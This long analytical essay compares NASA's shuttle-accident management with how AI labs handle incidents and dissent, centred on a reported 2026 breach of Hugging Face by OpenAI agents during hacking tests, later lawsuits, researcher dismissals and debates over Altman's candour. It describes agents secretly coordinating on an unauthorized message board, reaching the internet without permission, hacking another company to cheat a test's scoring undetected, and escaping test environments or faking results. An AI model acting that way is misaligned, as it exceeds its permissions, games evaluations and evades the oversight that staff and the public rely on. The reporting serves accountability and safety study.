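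NASA's leaders set flight schedules that discouraged delays. According to the Rogers Commission, they planned 24 flights a year by 1990 without providing the resources to fly that often, and nine flights in 1985 had already strained the system. Before *Columbia*'s last flight, NASA had set a deadline for completing the core of the International Space Station, and headquarters distributed a screensaver that counted down to it. A manager who declared foam a danger to the crew would have delayed the flights needed to meet this deadline.

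Managers also took silence for agreement. After Kilminster read out Thiokol's new recommendation, Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody replied. Boisjoly had already lost the argument inside his own company and saw no point in continuing. To object, he would have had to contradict his superiors in front of their customer. Reinartz might have learned more by asking Boisjoly, Thompson and Lund individually whether they would launch. NASA also had no independent critic on the call. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative.

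Feynman found that NASA held the shuttle's flight software to stricter standards than its boosters. A separate group tested the software as a skeptical customer would and treated any error as very serious. It had found only about six in the program's history. Some managers took this as a reason to cut the testing, which Feynman thought would be a mistake. The software group worked in the same agency and on the same schedule as the booster project, so neither the agency nor the schedule made lax standards inevitable.

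### Vaughan's defense of the managers

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's managers had followed the agency's accepted rules and had not knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. Engineers and managers had together judged the O-ring damage acceptable on one flight after another, and each decision made the next seem reasonable, a process she called the normalization of deviance. NASA's engineering culture also required numerical evidence, and Boisjoly had little data to support his strong suspicion. Vaughan called the poor communication between the agency's layers "structural secrecy", according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

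Much of the testimony supports her. Mulloy said the launch broke no formal criterion and needed no waiver. Hardy refused to overrule the contractor, and NASA went ahead only after Thiokol signed a recommendation to launch. Boisjoly himself accepted that managers were entitled to hear an engineer's advice and decide against it. People who thought they were risking seven lives would probably not have asked for the recommendation in writing under their own names.

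But the managers had more warning than this account may suggest. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, argued with Mulloy during the private discussion and again after the call. McDonald said he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. So Mulloy and Reinartz knew that at least one senior person at Thiokol still objected. Program rules also required managers to report critical problems to Aldrich. Mulloy could claim he had followed them only because they let him decide whether his own project's problem was critical.

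If Vaughan is right, dismissing Mulloy would have done little to prevent another accident, because a conscientious successor would have inherited the same rules and habit of accepting damage. The loss of *Columbia* under different managers 17 years later fits this prediction. Her account shifts some responsibility from the managers on the call to the leaders who set the schedule, decided who had to prove what, and let project managers classify their own problems. Those leaders could have changed these arrangements months before the launch decision.

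### What NASA failed to keep after 1986

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) applies Vaughan's ideas to both accidents and finds that NASA had not fixed the organizational causes of the first. Vaughan largely wrote this chapter, so it does not independently confirm her theory. But other parts of the Board's report reach similar conclusions. The chapter on organizational causes lists habits that the Rogers Commission would have recognized, such as reliance on past success in place of testing, and barriers that "stifled professional differences of opinion".

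In response to the Rogers Commission, NASA redesigned the booster joint, which did not cause another accident, and created a safety office at headquarters. But the shuttle's safety staff still depended largely on the shuttle program for funding, so they were poorly placed to challenge it. The Board found them largely silent during *Columbia*'s flight, as the Commission had found their predecessors in 1986.

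NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* also describes several steps that reduced the number of flights the agency needed. NASA took them after the Commission blamed the country's reliance on the shuttle for "relentless pressure" to fly more often. By 2003 the space station's deadline had brought the pressure back. The Board held the White House and Congress partly responsible, because their decisions had helped create the constraints under which NASA flew the shuttle. Feynman had advised NASA in 1986 to propose only schedules it had a reasonable chance of meeting, even if the government then refused to pay for them.

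## How AI lab leaders respond to incidents and dissent

After each shuttle accident, an official inquiry published what NASA's managers had known and when. AI labs have mostly investigated their own incidents, so outsiders depend heavily on what a lab's leaders choose to tell them. Employees see more, and can observe how soon leaders disclose an incident, whom they blame, what they change, and what happens to the people who reported the problem.

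### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which together show that its staff had noticed trouble weeks before the breach.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
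|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an unauthorized message board, and agents were reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response by senior leaders |
| June 27 | A security alert led to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 | Someone or something had taken control of an internal server | Took the server offline, repaired it and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
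| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| July 19 and 20 | A new alert led to stolen Hugging Face credentials | Stopped the tests and contacted Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI's agents were responsible | Told the public |

The main attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to July 13. OpenAI discovered its role a week after the attack ended and disclosed it quickly, one day later. Its staff had seen agents misbehaving more than six weeks before the attack began. Leaders can disclose only what they know, so the speed of an announcement is weak evidence of whether bad news reaches them.

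On June 27, the on-call staff traced the alert to agents that were using an internal server as a message board. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the board's existence was still "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response. At NASA in 1986, Reinartz decided not to tell Aldrich about the engineers' objection. OpenAI has not described a similar decision, and the information may have stayed with the people who handled the alert. The company wrote in August that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

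### Blame and changes

OpenAI's account became more self-critical over five weeks. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was working with Hugging Face to address an "unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". It said its own security team had discovered the unusual activity, but did not mention the warnings in May and June. Its leaders may not have known about them yet, and OpenAI described its findings as preliminary. In August it wrote that the incident "should never have occurred".

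In its August technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," but in the summary published the same day, it wrote that they "should have." The summary's wording amounts to an admission that OpenAI ought to have responded earlier, while "could" means only that it was possible. Employees who read both might reasonably wonder which version their leaders believed.

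Neither document blames a named employee. OpenAI attributed the breach to flaws in training, impossible test questions, previously unknown weaknesses in another company's software, and its own gaps in monitoring and escalation. Not blaming individuals gives on-call staff less reason to hide wrong decisions, but leaders can also do it to protect themselves. O'Neill included Alcoa's executives in the blame for a worker's death, but OpenAI's documents do not name the executive who decided how closely to monitor hacking tests.

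OpenAI already had a system that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used the system on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the hacking tests. OpenAI later estimated that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company had a good reason to switch off some safeguards, because testers cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. But monitoring a model does not make it less capable, so OpenAI could have left the monitors on during the tests.

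OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or testing. It also promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. These changes address the failures of May and June more directly than the training pauses do. If the new rules work, on-call staff facing an alert like June's would know whom to call and would not have to judge alone how serious it was.

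### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), three researchers from these groups describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment for the assessment, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted records of what the agents had done.

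The investigation corrected part of OpenAI's first account. In July, the company had said the agents broke into Hugging Face to get test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents were trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat undetected. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

However, Wijk and colleagues focused mainly on July 7 to July 13. They did not cover OpenAI's investigation, its planned fixes, or the earlier incidents in training, and they had no chance to read the company's report before publication. Their findings are therefore good evidence about the agents but almost no evidence about whether managers handled the warnings well.

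OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published version. Wijk and colleagues stated that, except where they noted it, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions, and they called the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI could have avoided scrutiny by refusing them access, but a company that sets the scope of an inquiry can share a lot of evidence about its models while keeping its executives' decisions private. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted that OpenAI had also not published the instructions its researchers gave the agents.

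METR has since asked for outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it had documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. To learn why an alert went no further in June, those investigators would need to interview the on-call staff and read their messages, as the Rogers Commission questioned the managers who had been on the teleconference.

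### Breaches that came to light later

Other breaches took longer to become public. California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. News organizations reported the intrusion about three months later, on September 23. OpenAI may not have discovered the access immediately, so the gap does not show how long its leaders waited after learning of it. The date they learned of it matters most for judging their candor.

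In a July 28 update, OpenAI said its review had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face breach. It also described a small number of cases in which models had used exposed passwords to enter accounts on other services, and promised to notify the owners. A company that discloses early will often have to add worse news later, and critics may then treat its first statement as a cover-up. Leaders can reduce this risk by saying which records they have checked and when they expect to finish checking the rest.

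Anthropic disclosed its own breaches nine days after OpenAI's announcement and months after the first breach occurred. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that Meta also acknowledged that its models had hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI's announcement may have prompted both companies to search their own records, which would be to their credit. Or they may have already known about their breaches and found them easier to admit after a rival had admitted a larger one. The announcements alone don't show which explanation is right, but employees who saw when the search began could tell.

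In early September, OpenAI still had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, according to Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures. He told Axios, in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, that he wanted one and that other labs lacked one too. Without a policy, leaders decide whether to disclose an incident after they know how embarrassing it is. A rule requiring disclosure within, say, five days of confirming that a model had entered someone else's system would commit them beforehand, much as an error budget commits a software company to delay new features if its service becomes too unreliable.

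### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face hack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of developing advanced models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. Bonta called the hack the "predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to CBS News's *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

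OpenAI disputes the allegations, and no court has ruled on them. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. He told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, including detailed reports and stronger safeguards.

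Pusateri is right that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, though other labs' failures do not excuse OpenAI's handling of its own warnings. Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had prepared a suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The suit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites examples including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police.

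The public evidence supports Bonta's charge of poor oversight better than his claim that growth was the reason for it. OpenAI has admitted that staff saw warning signs and that it left its monitors off. But nothing in the published timeline indicates that the on-call staff let the test continue to meet a launch date, and the model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to sell. Internal messages about deadlines, like the emails that prosecutors obtained from Volkswagen, could settle whether growth was the reason.

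Bonta also said the breach was one of 80 known incidents. That figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are not 80 confirmed attacks on other companies. The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each incident as one violation by each defendant, the penalties for 80 incidents would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The state also wants court-ordered changes and the surrender of profits, which could cost the company far more.

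The lawsuit may also affect what labs disclose, because a company whose own incident count appears in a complaint against it has a reason to count less carefully next time. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, Bonta's office accuses OpenAI of withholding information by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with the office. A legal duty to report incidents would help, because labs that reported honestly would be at less of a disadvantage to labs that kept quiet.

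### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood. Their accounts appear in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's reply |
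|---|---|---|
| Mikita Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety groups | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Tomek Korbak | The way he had communicated with METR | Nobody gave him details or put anything in writing |
| Jasmine Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | She once needed the access for work and could not get it removed |

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had each broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a statement that Financial Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said the company does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. They added that it remained "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, which implies that they did not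 think the researchers had acted in good faith.

The researchers replied in an open letter that they had followed "the working norms of the time" and had discussed their outside contacts with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They denied being the source of a press leak and said that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email.

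Both sides agree that researchers talked to outside groups, as OpenAI had encouraged them to do, and that Wang had access to an executive's inbox. They disagree about whether the researchers went beyond what the company had allowed, and whether it would have dismissed someone less outspoken for the same conduct. Both could be partly right, because a company can find a real violation and still enforce the rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome.

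OpenAI has not published its evidence, and it says it generally keeps employment matters private. Privacy protects employees as well as the company, but leaves colleagues to guess what the offense was. A researcher who knows only that Korbak lost his job over his communication with METR may stop answering METR's questions, even if Korbak did break a rule. The open letter warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Wang wrote on X that anyone at OpenAI who raised concerns "could be next, without being told why."

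Some evidence counts against the idea that OpenAI wanted to silence the researchers' views. The company said it strongly agreed with their recommendations, which included keeping outside evaluators and preserving humans' ability to monitor models. According to the letter, Wang coined "pacing" as a term for slowing AI development so that safety can catch up, and OpenAI was using the word in its own statements by August. Balesni had feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but on November 16 OpenAI announced that it was bringing in researchers from METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation group, TheWrap reported. California sued the same day, so the announcement may have had more than one purpose.

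In an earlier case, in April 2024, OpenAI fired two safety researchers for alleged leaks: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent time on the team. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they were accused of leaking. Two episodes are not enough to show that the company targets safety staff. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many people in other departments were fired for similar violations, and how many safety researchers broke the same rules but kept their jobs.

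OpenAI's leaders could answer the accusation without publishing personnel files. They could give each researcher the reasons in writing, let someone who does not report to the leaders compare the case with earlier ones, and tell the remaining staff what they may discuss with METR and who can approve an exception. The last step would probably do the most to limit the fear the letter described, because employees who know the rules would not have to infer them from a colleague's dismissal.

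### Resignations and exit agreements

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3, 2026, calling the company's culture "broken." KTOK's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that he wanted AI labs to adopt safety standards as strict as those of nuclear power plants. He argued that failures of safety controls were common across the industry.

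Pusateri replied that OpenAI makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. The company had already paused training of its most advanced models, which partly supports this reply. But Robinson's complaint was about culture, and a company with a bad culture may also pause training because its usual way of working has failed.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September after three years of research on model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Nolan reported that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to win the race because their rivals would be less careful. If he is right, understanding the danger is not enough to make a lab more cautious.

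Two senior Anthropic employees publicly supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and said he was writing only for himself, said that more senior employees were more concerned. Their posts, which are not an official reply from Anthropic, suggest that at least some senior researchers felt able to criticize the company's position publicly while still working there, though a junior engineer might not feel as secure.

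The number of former employees who speak out also depends on what they have signed. OpenAI's exit agreements contained non-disparagement terms until the company withdrew them in 2024. Such terms forbid people to criticize a former employer, even truthfully. Suppose ten safety researchers leave each of two labs because they distrust its leaders. Five speak publicly after leaving the lab without such terms, but only one takes the risk after leaving the lab that has them. The second lab appears to have a fifth as many critics, although the same number of researchers left each lab out of distrust.

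Comparisons over time have the same problem. If more people criticized OpenAI after 2024 than before, its culture might have become worse, or its former employees might have been freer to talk. Even after the terms are withdrawn, former employees normally still have to protect confidential information, so they may be able to call a culture broken but not describe the events that led them to that view.

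Former employees who speak out are an unusual group, because people with strong objections are more likely both to leave and to write about it. Others may stay because they trust their leaders, hope to change the lab from inside or are waiting to sell their shares. If 20 researchers publicly denounce a lab of several thousand people, outsiders cannot tell whether 2% or 50% of the staff agree. Silence does not mean that staff are satisfied, either. Public criticism of Anthropic by former staff had been rare before Coxon, which could reflect better leadership, greater loyalty or valuable shares.

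Individual accounts are more useful when they contain facts that others can check. People who knew the work of Leike's team could support his complaint about computing power. Robinson's word "broken" is a judgment, and readers could weigh it better if they knew which failures he had seen and how his managers had responded. A former employee's job also affects what they know. Coxon had worked at both labs, so he could compare them, but as a researcher on training he may have known little about how executives decided to disclose a breach.

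## Words, deeds and candor

When Jan Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat at OpenAI, he was comparing what its leaders had promised with what his team had received. Tony Simons, a management researcher at Cornell University, calls this kind of employee judgment "behavioral integrity". His *Behavioral Integrity* (2002) defines it as the perceived pattern of alignment between a manager's words and deeds. It covers whether managers keep their promises and act on the values they profess.

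A leader can keep a promise and get no credit for it, because credit depends on what employees perceive. Suppose a chief executive promises never to release a model before its tests are finished. She later delays a launch by three weeks so that the testers can finish, but tells everyone that the lab is short of chips. Almost nobody knows that she kept her promise. *Revisiting Behavioral Integrity* (2022), a review of 20 years of research, warns that employees' perceptions can also be biased in several ways.

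Two employees may judge the same manager differently. Simons, Friedman and colleagues (2008) surveyed 1,944 employees at 107 American hotels for *The Importance of Behavioral Integrity in a Multicultural Workplace*. African American employees were especially sensitive to broken and kept promises, and they rated African American managers more harshly than other managers. Simons and colleagues suggest that a history of deception teaches people to watch for more of it. Their examples include the Tuskegee study, in which researchers deceived African American sharecroppers for 40 years into thinking they were being treated for syphilis. At an AI lab, a researcher who had waited for computing power that was promised to the Superalignment team but never arrived would probably examine the next promise more closely than a new colleague would.

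Behavioral integrity is consistency between a leader's words and deeds, whether or not the leader's values are good. A chief executive who announces that the lab will take more risks than its rivals to ship first, and then does so, has high behavioral integrity. Employees know what to expect from such a person, but the lab is still dangerous. Simons and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is not enough to earn trust, because people also want their managers to be caring and competent.

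### Praising safety and then overriding it

Employees can learn more from one broken promise than from one kept promise. Suppose a leader who puts safety first sides with the safety team in 95 percent of its disputes with the product team, while a leader who only claims to put safety first does so in 70 percent. An employee initially thinks her chief executive is equally likely to be either kind. If she sees him side with the safety team once, her estimate of the chance that he puts safety first should rise from 50 to about 58 percent, or fall to about 14 percent if she sees him overrule it instead. After overruling it, he would have to side with the safety team in the next six disputes to bring her estimate back to 50 percent.

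Insincere leaders also keep most of their promises, especially the easy ones. Employees can therefore learn much more when a leader keeps a difficult promise, such as one that requires the lab to give up a three-month lead over a rival.

A leader who praises safety and then overrides it can do more harm than one who says little. Suppose the chief executives of two labs each release a model before its hacking test is finished. The first has told her staff every month that anyone may stop a launch over safety, and the second has never raised the subject. The two models are equally risky on launch day, and engineers at both labs learn that this launch mattered more than this test. But engineers at the first lab also learn that they can't rely on what their chief executive tells them about safety.

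An engineer at the first lab may have taken her at her word and tried to stop the launch. Colleagues who saw him fail will be slower to try it themselves. If she later decides that a particular test must finish, they may treat her announcement as another slogan. People also tend to judge a lapse more harshly in someone who has preached against it, such as a professor who plagiarizes after giving a speech on academic honesty.

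Saying nothing about safety also does harm. Employees who never hear about it will infer its priority from schedules and bonuses, and at a lab in a hurry they will probably conclude that it ranks low. Most studies in this field measure how consistent a leader seems, without separating leaders who broke promises from leaders who made few, so the case against hypocritical leaders depends more on reasoning than on data.

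Leaders can reduce the risk of hypocrisy by promising less. Every launch carries some risk, so any company that promises "Safety always comes first" will soon break its word. A lab can keep a narrower promise, such as "No model ships before the hacking test is complete," and employees can tell whether it has.

### The evidence from hotels

The best-known study of behavioral integrity, *The Benefits of Walking Your Talk* (Simons, McLean Parks and Tomlinson, 2018), combined surveys of 6,800 workers at 76 American hotels of the same brand with the hotels' operational and financial data. Managers' behavioral integrity accounted for 13 percent of the variation in profitability between hotels. Workers' trust in their managers, commitment to the hotel and willingness to do more for guests than their jobs required explained part of this relationship. *The Integrity Dividend* (Simons, 2012) reports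 that hotels with high-scoring managers also had lower staff turnover and more satisfied guests.

Explaining 13 percent of the variation is equivalent to a correlation of about .36. With only 76 hotels, the margin of error for a simple correlation of that size runs from about .15 to .54, so behavioral integrity might account for anywhere from 2 to 29 percent of the variation.

According to Simons, in a passage quoted in the blog post *What is trust worth to a company?*, improving a manager's integrity score by one-eighth of a point on a five-point scale could be expected to raise a hotel's profit by 2.5 percent of revenue, or more than $250,000 a year. That wording assumes that integrity causes profit. The reverse is also plausible, because a manager whose hotel is losing money may have to cancel the raises and repairs she promised. But the profit figures came from the hotels' accounts, so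 workers' fondness for their manager could not have inflated both measures.

### Trust, commitment and performance

*How Leader Alignment of Words and Deeds Affects Followers*, a 2015 meta-analysis that Simons co-wrote, pooled 35 samples of employees. The last column below gives an estimate of how much the true correlation varies between settings.

| What the studies compared with behavioral integrity | Corrected correlation | Range across settings |
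|---|---|---|
| Trust in the leader | .78 | .52 and above |
| Commitment to the organization | .56 | .37 to .75 |
| Performance of assigned tasks | .27 | .02 to .53 |
| Voluntary help beyond assigned tasks | .26 | .19 to .32 |

The correlation with trust is remarkably high, perhaps because an employee who agrees that her boss keeps promises has nearly said that she trusts him. Most of the studies also measured everything at one time, which raises the same doubts as in the research on safety climate.

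Behavioral integrity correlates less strongly with performance, and trust and commitment explained only part of that relationship. Simons has proposed that consistent leaders also make it clearer what they want, which saves employees the effort of guessing. That would fit Lyubykh and colleagues' finding that leaders who give clear tasks have the largest effect on safety climate. However, the meta-analysis of behavioral integrity did not measure clarity, so something else could explain the rest.

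Moral integrity, meaning adherence to values that the observer finds acceptable, had a correlation of .67 with trust, which was weaker than the correlation for behavioral integrity. The researchers had expected moral integrity to have the stronger relationship. They suggest that employees deciding whether to depend on someone care most about how reliable that person's word is. If so, safety researchers at a lab might trust a blunt chief executive whose priorities they dislike over an agreeable one whose assurances are unreliable.

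The meta-analysis mainly covered direct supervisors. The survey of 107 hotels found that senior managers' integrity also affected attitudes and behavior lower in the organization, but this is weaker support for claims about chief executives. Much of the evidence comes from Simons, who proposed the concept and helped write the meta-analysis and both hotel studies.

### Following rules and admitting mistakes

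Hospitals want nurses to follow safety rules and to admit when they break them. These aims can conflict, because a head nurse who insists on the rules may frighten nurses into hiding their mistakes. Leroy, Dierynck and colleagues, including Simons, examined whether head nurses whose actions match their words can achieve both aims in *Behavioral integrity for safety, priority of safety, psychological safety, and patient safety* (2012).

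The study covered 54 nursing teams, each with a head nurse and at least three nurses who reported to her. According to Infection Control Today, nurses filled in paper questionnaires and put them in a sealed box or envelope to stay anonymous. Six months later, the researchers looked at how many treatment errors the teams had reported.

Teams whose head nurses acted in line with what they said about safety gave safety a higher priority. They also had more psychological safety, the shared belief that people can admit a mistake or raise a problem without suffering for it. Teams that gave safety a higher priority reported fewer errors to their head nurses, while teams with more psychological safety reported more errors.

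Both results could be good news for patients. Suppose the nurses on one ward make 40 errors a month and report a quarter of them, while those on another make 20 and report three quarters. The second ward has half as many errors but reports 15, compared with 10 on the first. Leroy and colleagues also found that the link between giving safety higher priority and fewer reported errors was stronger in teams with more psychological safety. That would make sense if reported errors track actual errors more closely where people feel free to report them.

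However, nobody counted errors independently, for example by checking patients' charts. Head nurses' integrity was associated with both rule-following and openness, as nurses described them, but the study does not show that fewer patients came to harm. Good staffing might also make it easier for the head nurse to keep her word and for everyone else to follow the rules.

An AI lab has the same difficulty when its managers tell engineers both to follow the testing plan and to admit when they haven't. The engineer in the earlier example, who marked spoiled runs as failed break-ins, had no reason to expect thanks for admitting the fault. The engineer might have told a team lead who had promised extra time for such problems and had given it the last two times.

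### The board's charge against Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman over how he had communicated with it. Simons's research, by contrast, examines how employees judge their managers. Altman's staff could observe how he treated them but had little way of knowing what he told the directors.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman would leave as chief executive and as a director, and that Mira Murati would take over temporarily. According to Fortune (2023), the board wrote that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. The board gave no example. Greg Brockman, whom the board had removed as chairman, resigned within hours.

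Much of the company then threatened to leave. The vast majority of employees signed a letter supporting Altman's return, and he was back in less than a week, according to Reuters' *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars* (2026).

The letter is strong evidence that employees wanted Altman back, but weak evidence about whether he had been candid with the board. Some signers no doubt trusted him from experience. Others may have feared that the company would collapse and that they would lose their jobs and the value of their shares. The nurses in Leroy and colleagues' study could criticize their boss anonymously, but an OpenAI employee who didn't sign might have had to explain why to colleagues.

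Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She said this left the board unable to tell how well those processes were working. She also said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

By then the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the earlier board, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, cited the review in his response to Toner.

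Toner's account and the review's conclusions conflict less than they appear to. Directors may stop trusting a chief executive because he misinforms them about safety procedures, even if they don't think any particular product is dangerous. And the lawyers could find that his conduct did not require his removal without finding that he had been candid. But OpenAI announced the conclusions without publishing the evidence behind them, so outsiders could not tell how the lawyers had assessed the claims about safety processes.

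### The trial of 2026

Altman's candor became an issue again in spring 2026, when a lawsuit by Elon Musk came to trial in Oakland, California. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its early years, claimed that its leaders had broken an agreement to keep it a nonprofit working for the benefit of humanity. His lawyers tried to show that Altman could not be believed. While questioning Altman, they cited comments from eight witnesses, including Musk, that Altman had misled or lied to others. Reuters reported the following testimony.

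| Witness | Connection with OpenAI | What the witness said about Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati | Former chief technology officer | He was "not always" honest by the fall of 2023, undermined her work and set executives against one another |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and former director | Sutskever had collected examples of his shortcomings as a leader for more than a year |
| Joshua Achiam | OpenAI official | He had been honest in all their direct dealings |
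| Bret Taylor | Chairman, who joined after Altman's return | He had been forthright about his conflicts of interest |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | He believed himself to be "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" |

These witnesses could all be telling the truth. Achiam spoke only of his own experience, and a leader may be candid with one colleague and mislead another. Taylor was not on the board when it lost confidence in Altman, so his testimony does not contradict the directors who were. The witnesses also had different interests, since Murati and Sutskever had left OpenAI while Taylor still chaired it. OpenAI's lead lawyer called the attacks on Altman "character assassination" and said the other side lacked evidence for its claims.

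Sutskever's testimony suggests that he, at least, did not act on impulse in the dismissal. It doesn't show whether his examples were accurate or serious enough to justify firing a chief executive. A director who spends a year collecting examples of a colleague's failings may also start to see them too readily, much as suspicious employees, according to Simons and colleagues, find evidence for what they already believe.

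Some of the trial evidence was written long before the dispute and so depends less on memory. In a September 2022 memo to Altman about his leadership, Murati wrote, "The constant panic around our projects, people, goals etc generates chaos and churn." She added that the company talked about focus, but that "in practice our approach is do-everything and do it fast." This is a complaint about behavioral integrity in almost exactly Simons's sense, but in the quoted passages Murati does not accuse Altman of lying or mention safety.

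Other documents showed that Altman had billions of dollars invested in companies that worked with OpenAI. He testified that he generally withdrew from decisions where his interests might conflict, and that he did not think he had misled people in business. Taylor said Altman had sent the board a note listing his conflicts before the board updated its conflict-of-interest policy. Any claim that Altman concealed the investments from the people entitled to know is therefore disputed.

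The verdict did not settle whether Altman was honest. On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman (2026) points out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jurors did not rule on the merits of his complaint. Musk's lawyer had told them that OpenAI could not win if they disbelieved Altman, but their finding on timing did not require them to decide whether they believed him.

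PBS reported that Musk vowed to appeal. He had asked the court to remove Altman, who kept his job. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI, then valued at $852 billion, remained on track for one of the largest stock market listings in history.

### What OpenAI's staff could have learned

An employee who believed the board's account in November 2023 would have learned that even a successful chief executive could lose his job for misleading the people who oversee him. When the decision was reversed within a week, that employee might reasonably have concluded that the board had little power over Altman, and that telling it about a safety problem would achieve little.

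An employee who trusted Altman could conclude from the same week that it was the board that had failed to be candid. The directors had removed a leader whom most of the company supported and had not explained what he had done. The employee could also conclude that the staff had corrected the board's mistake, and might come to see future interventions in the name of oversight as a threat to the company.

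The review gave employees a third interpretation, that the dismissal was about a broken relationship and had little to do with safety. That might have reassured people who worked on the products, but it would have been less reassuring to anyone who had noticed that a board needs accurate information to oversee safety. If a chief executive tells directors that a review process works when it doesn't, they may approve a release they would otherwise have stopped, even if nobody was worried about the product beforehand.

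Employees could test these interpretations only against what they had seen. A researcher on the Superalignment team knew how the company had treated the team's requests for computing power, and an engineer might know that Altman had helped when asked. Neither had seen Altman's messages to the board. Murati's memo, titled "Feedback from Mira to Sam (only Sam had access to this)", became public more than three years after she wrote it.

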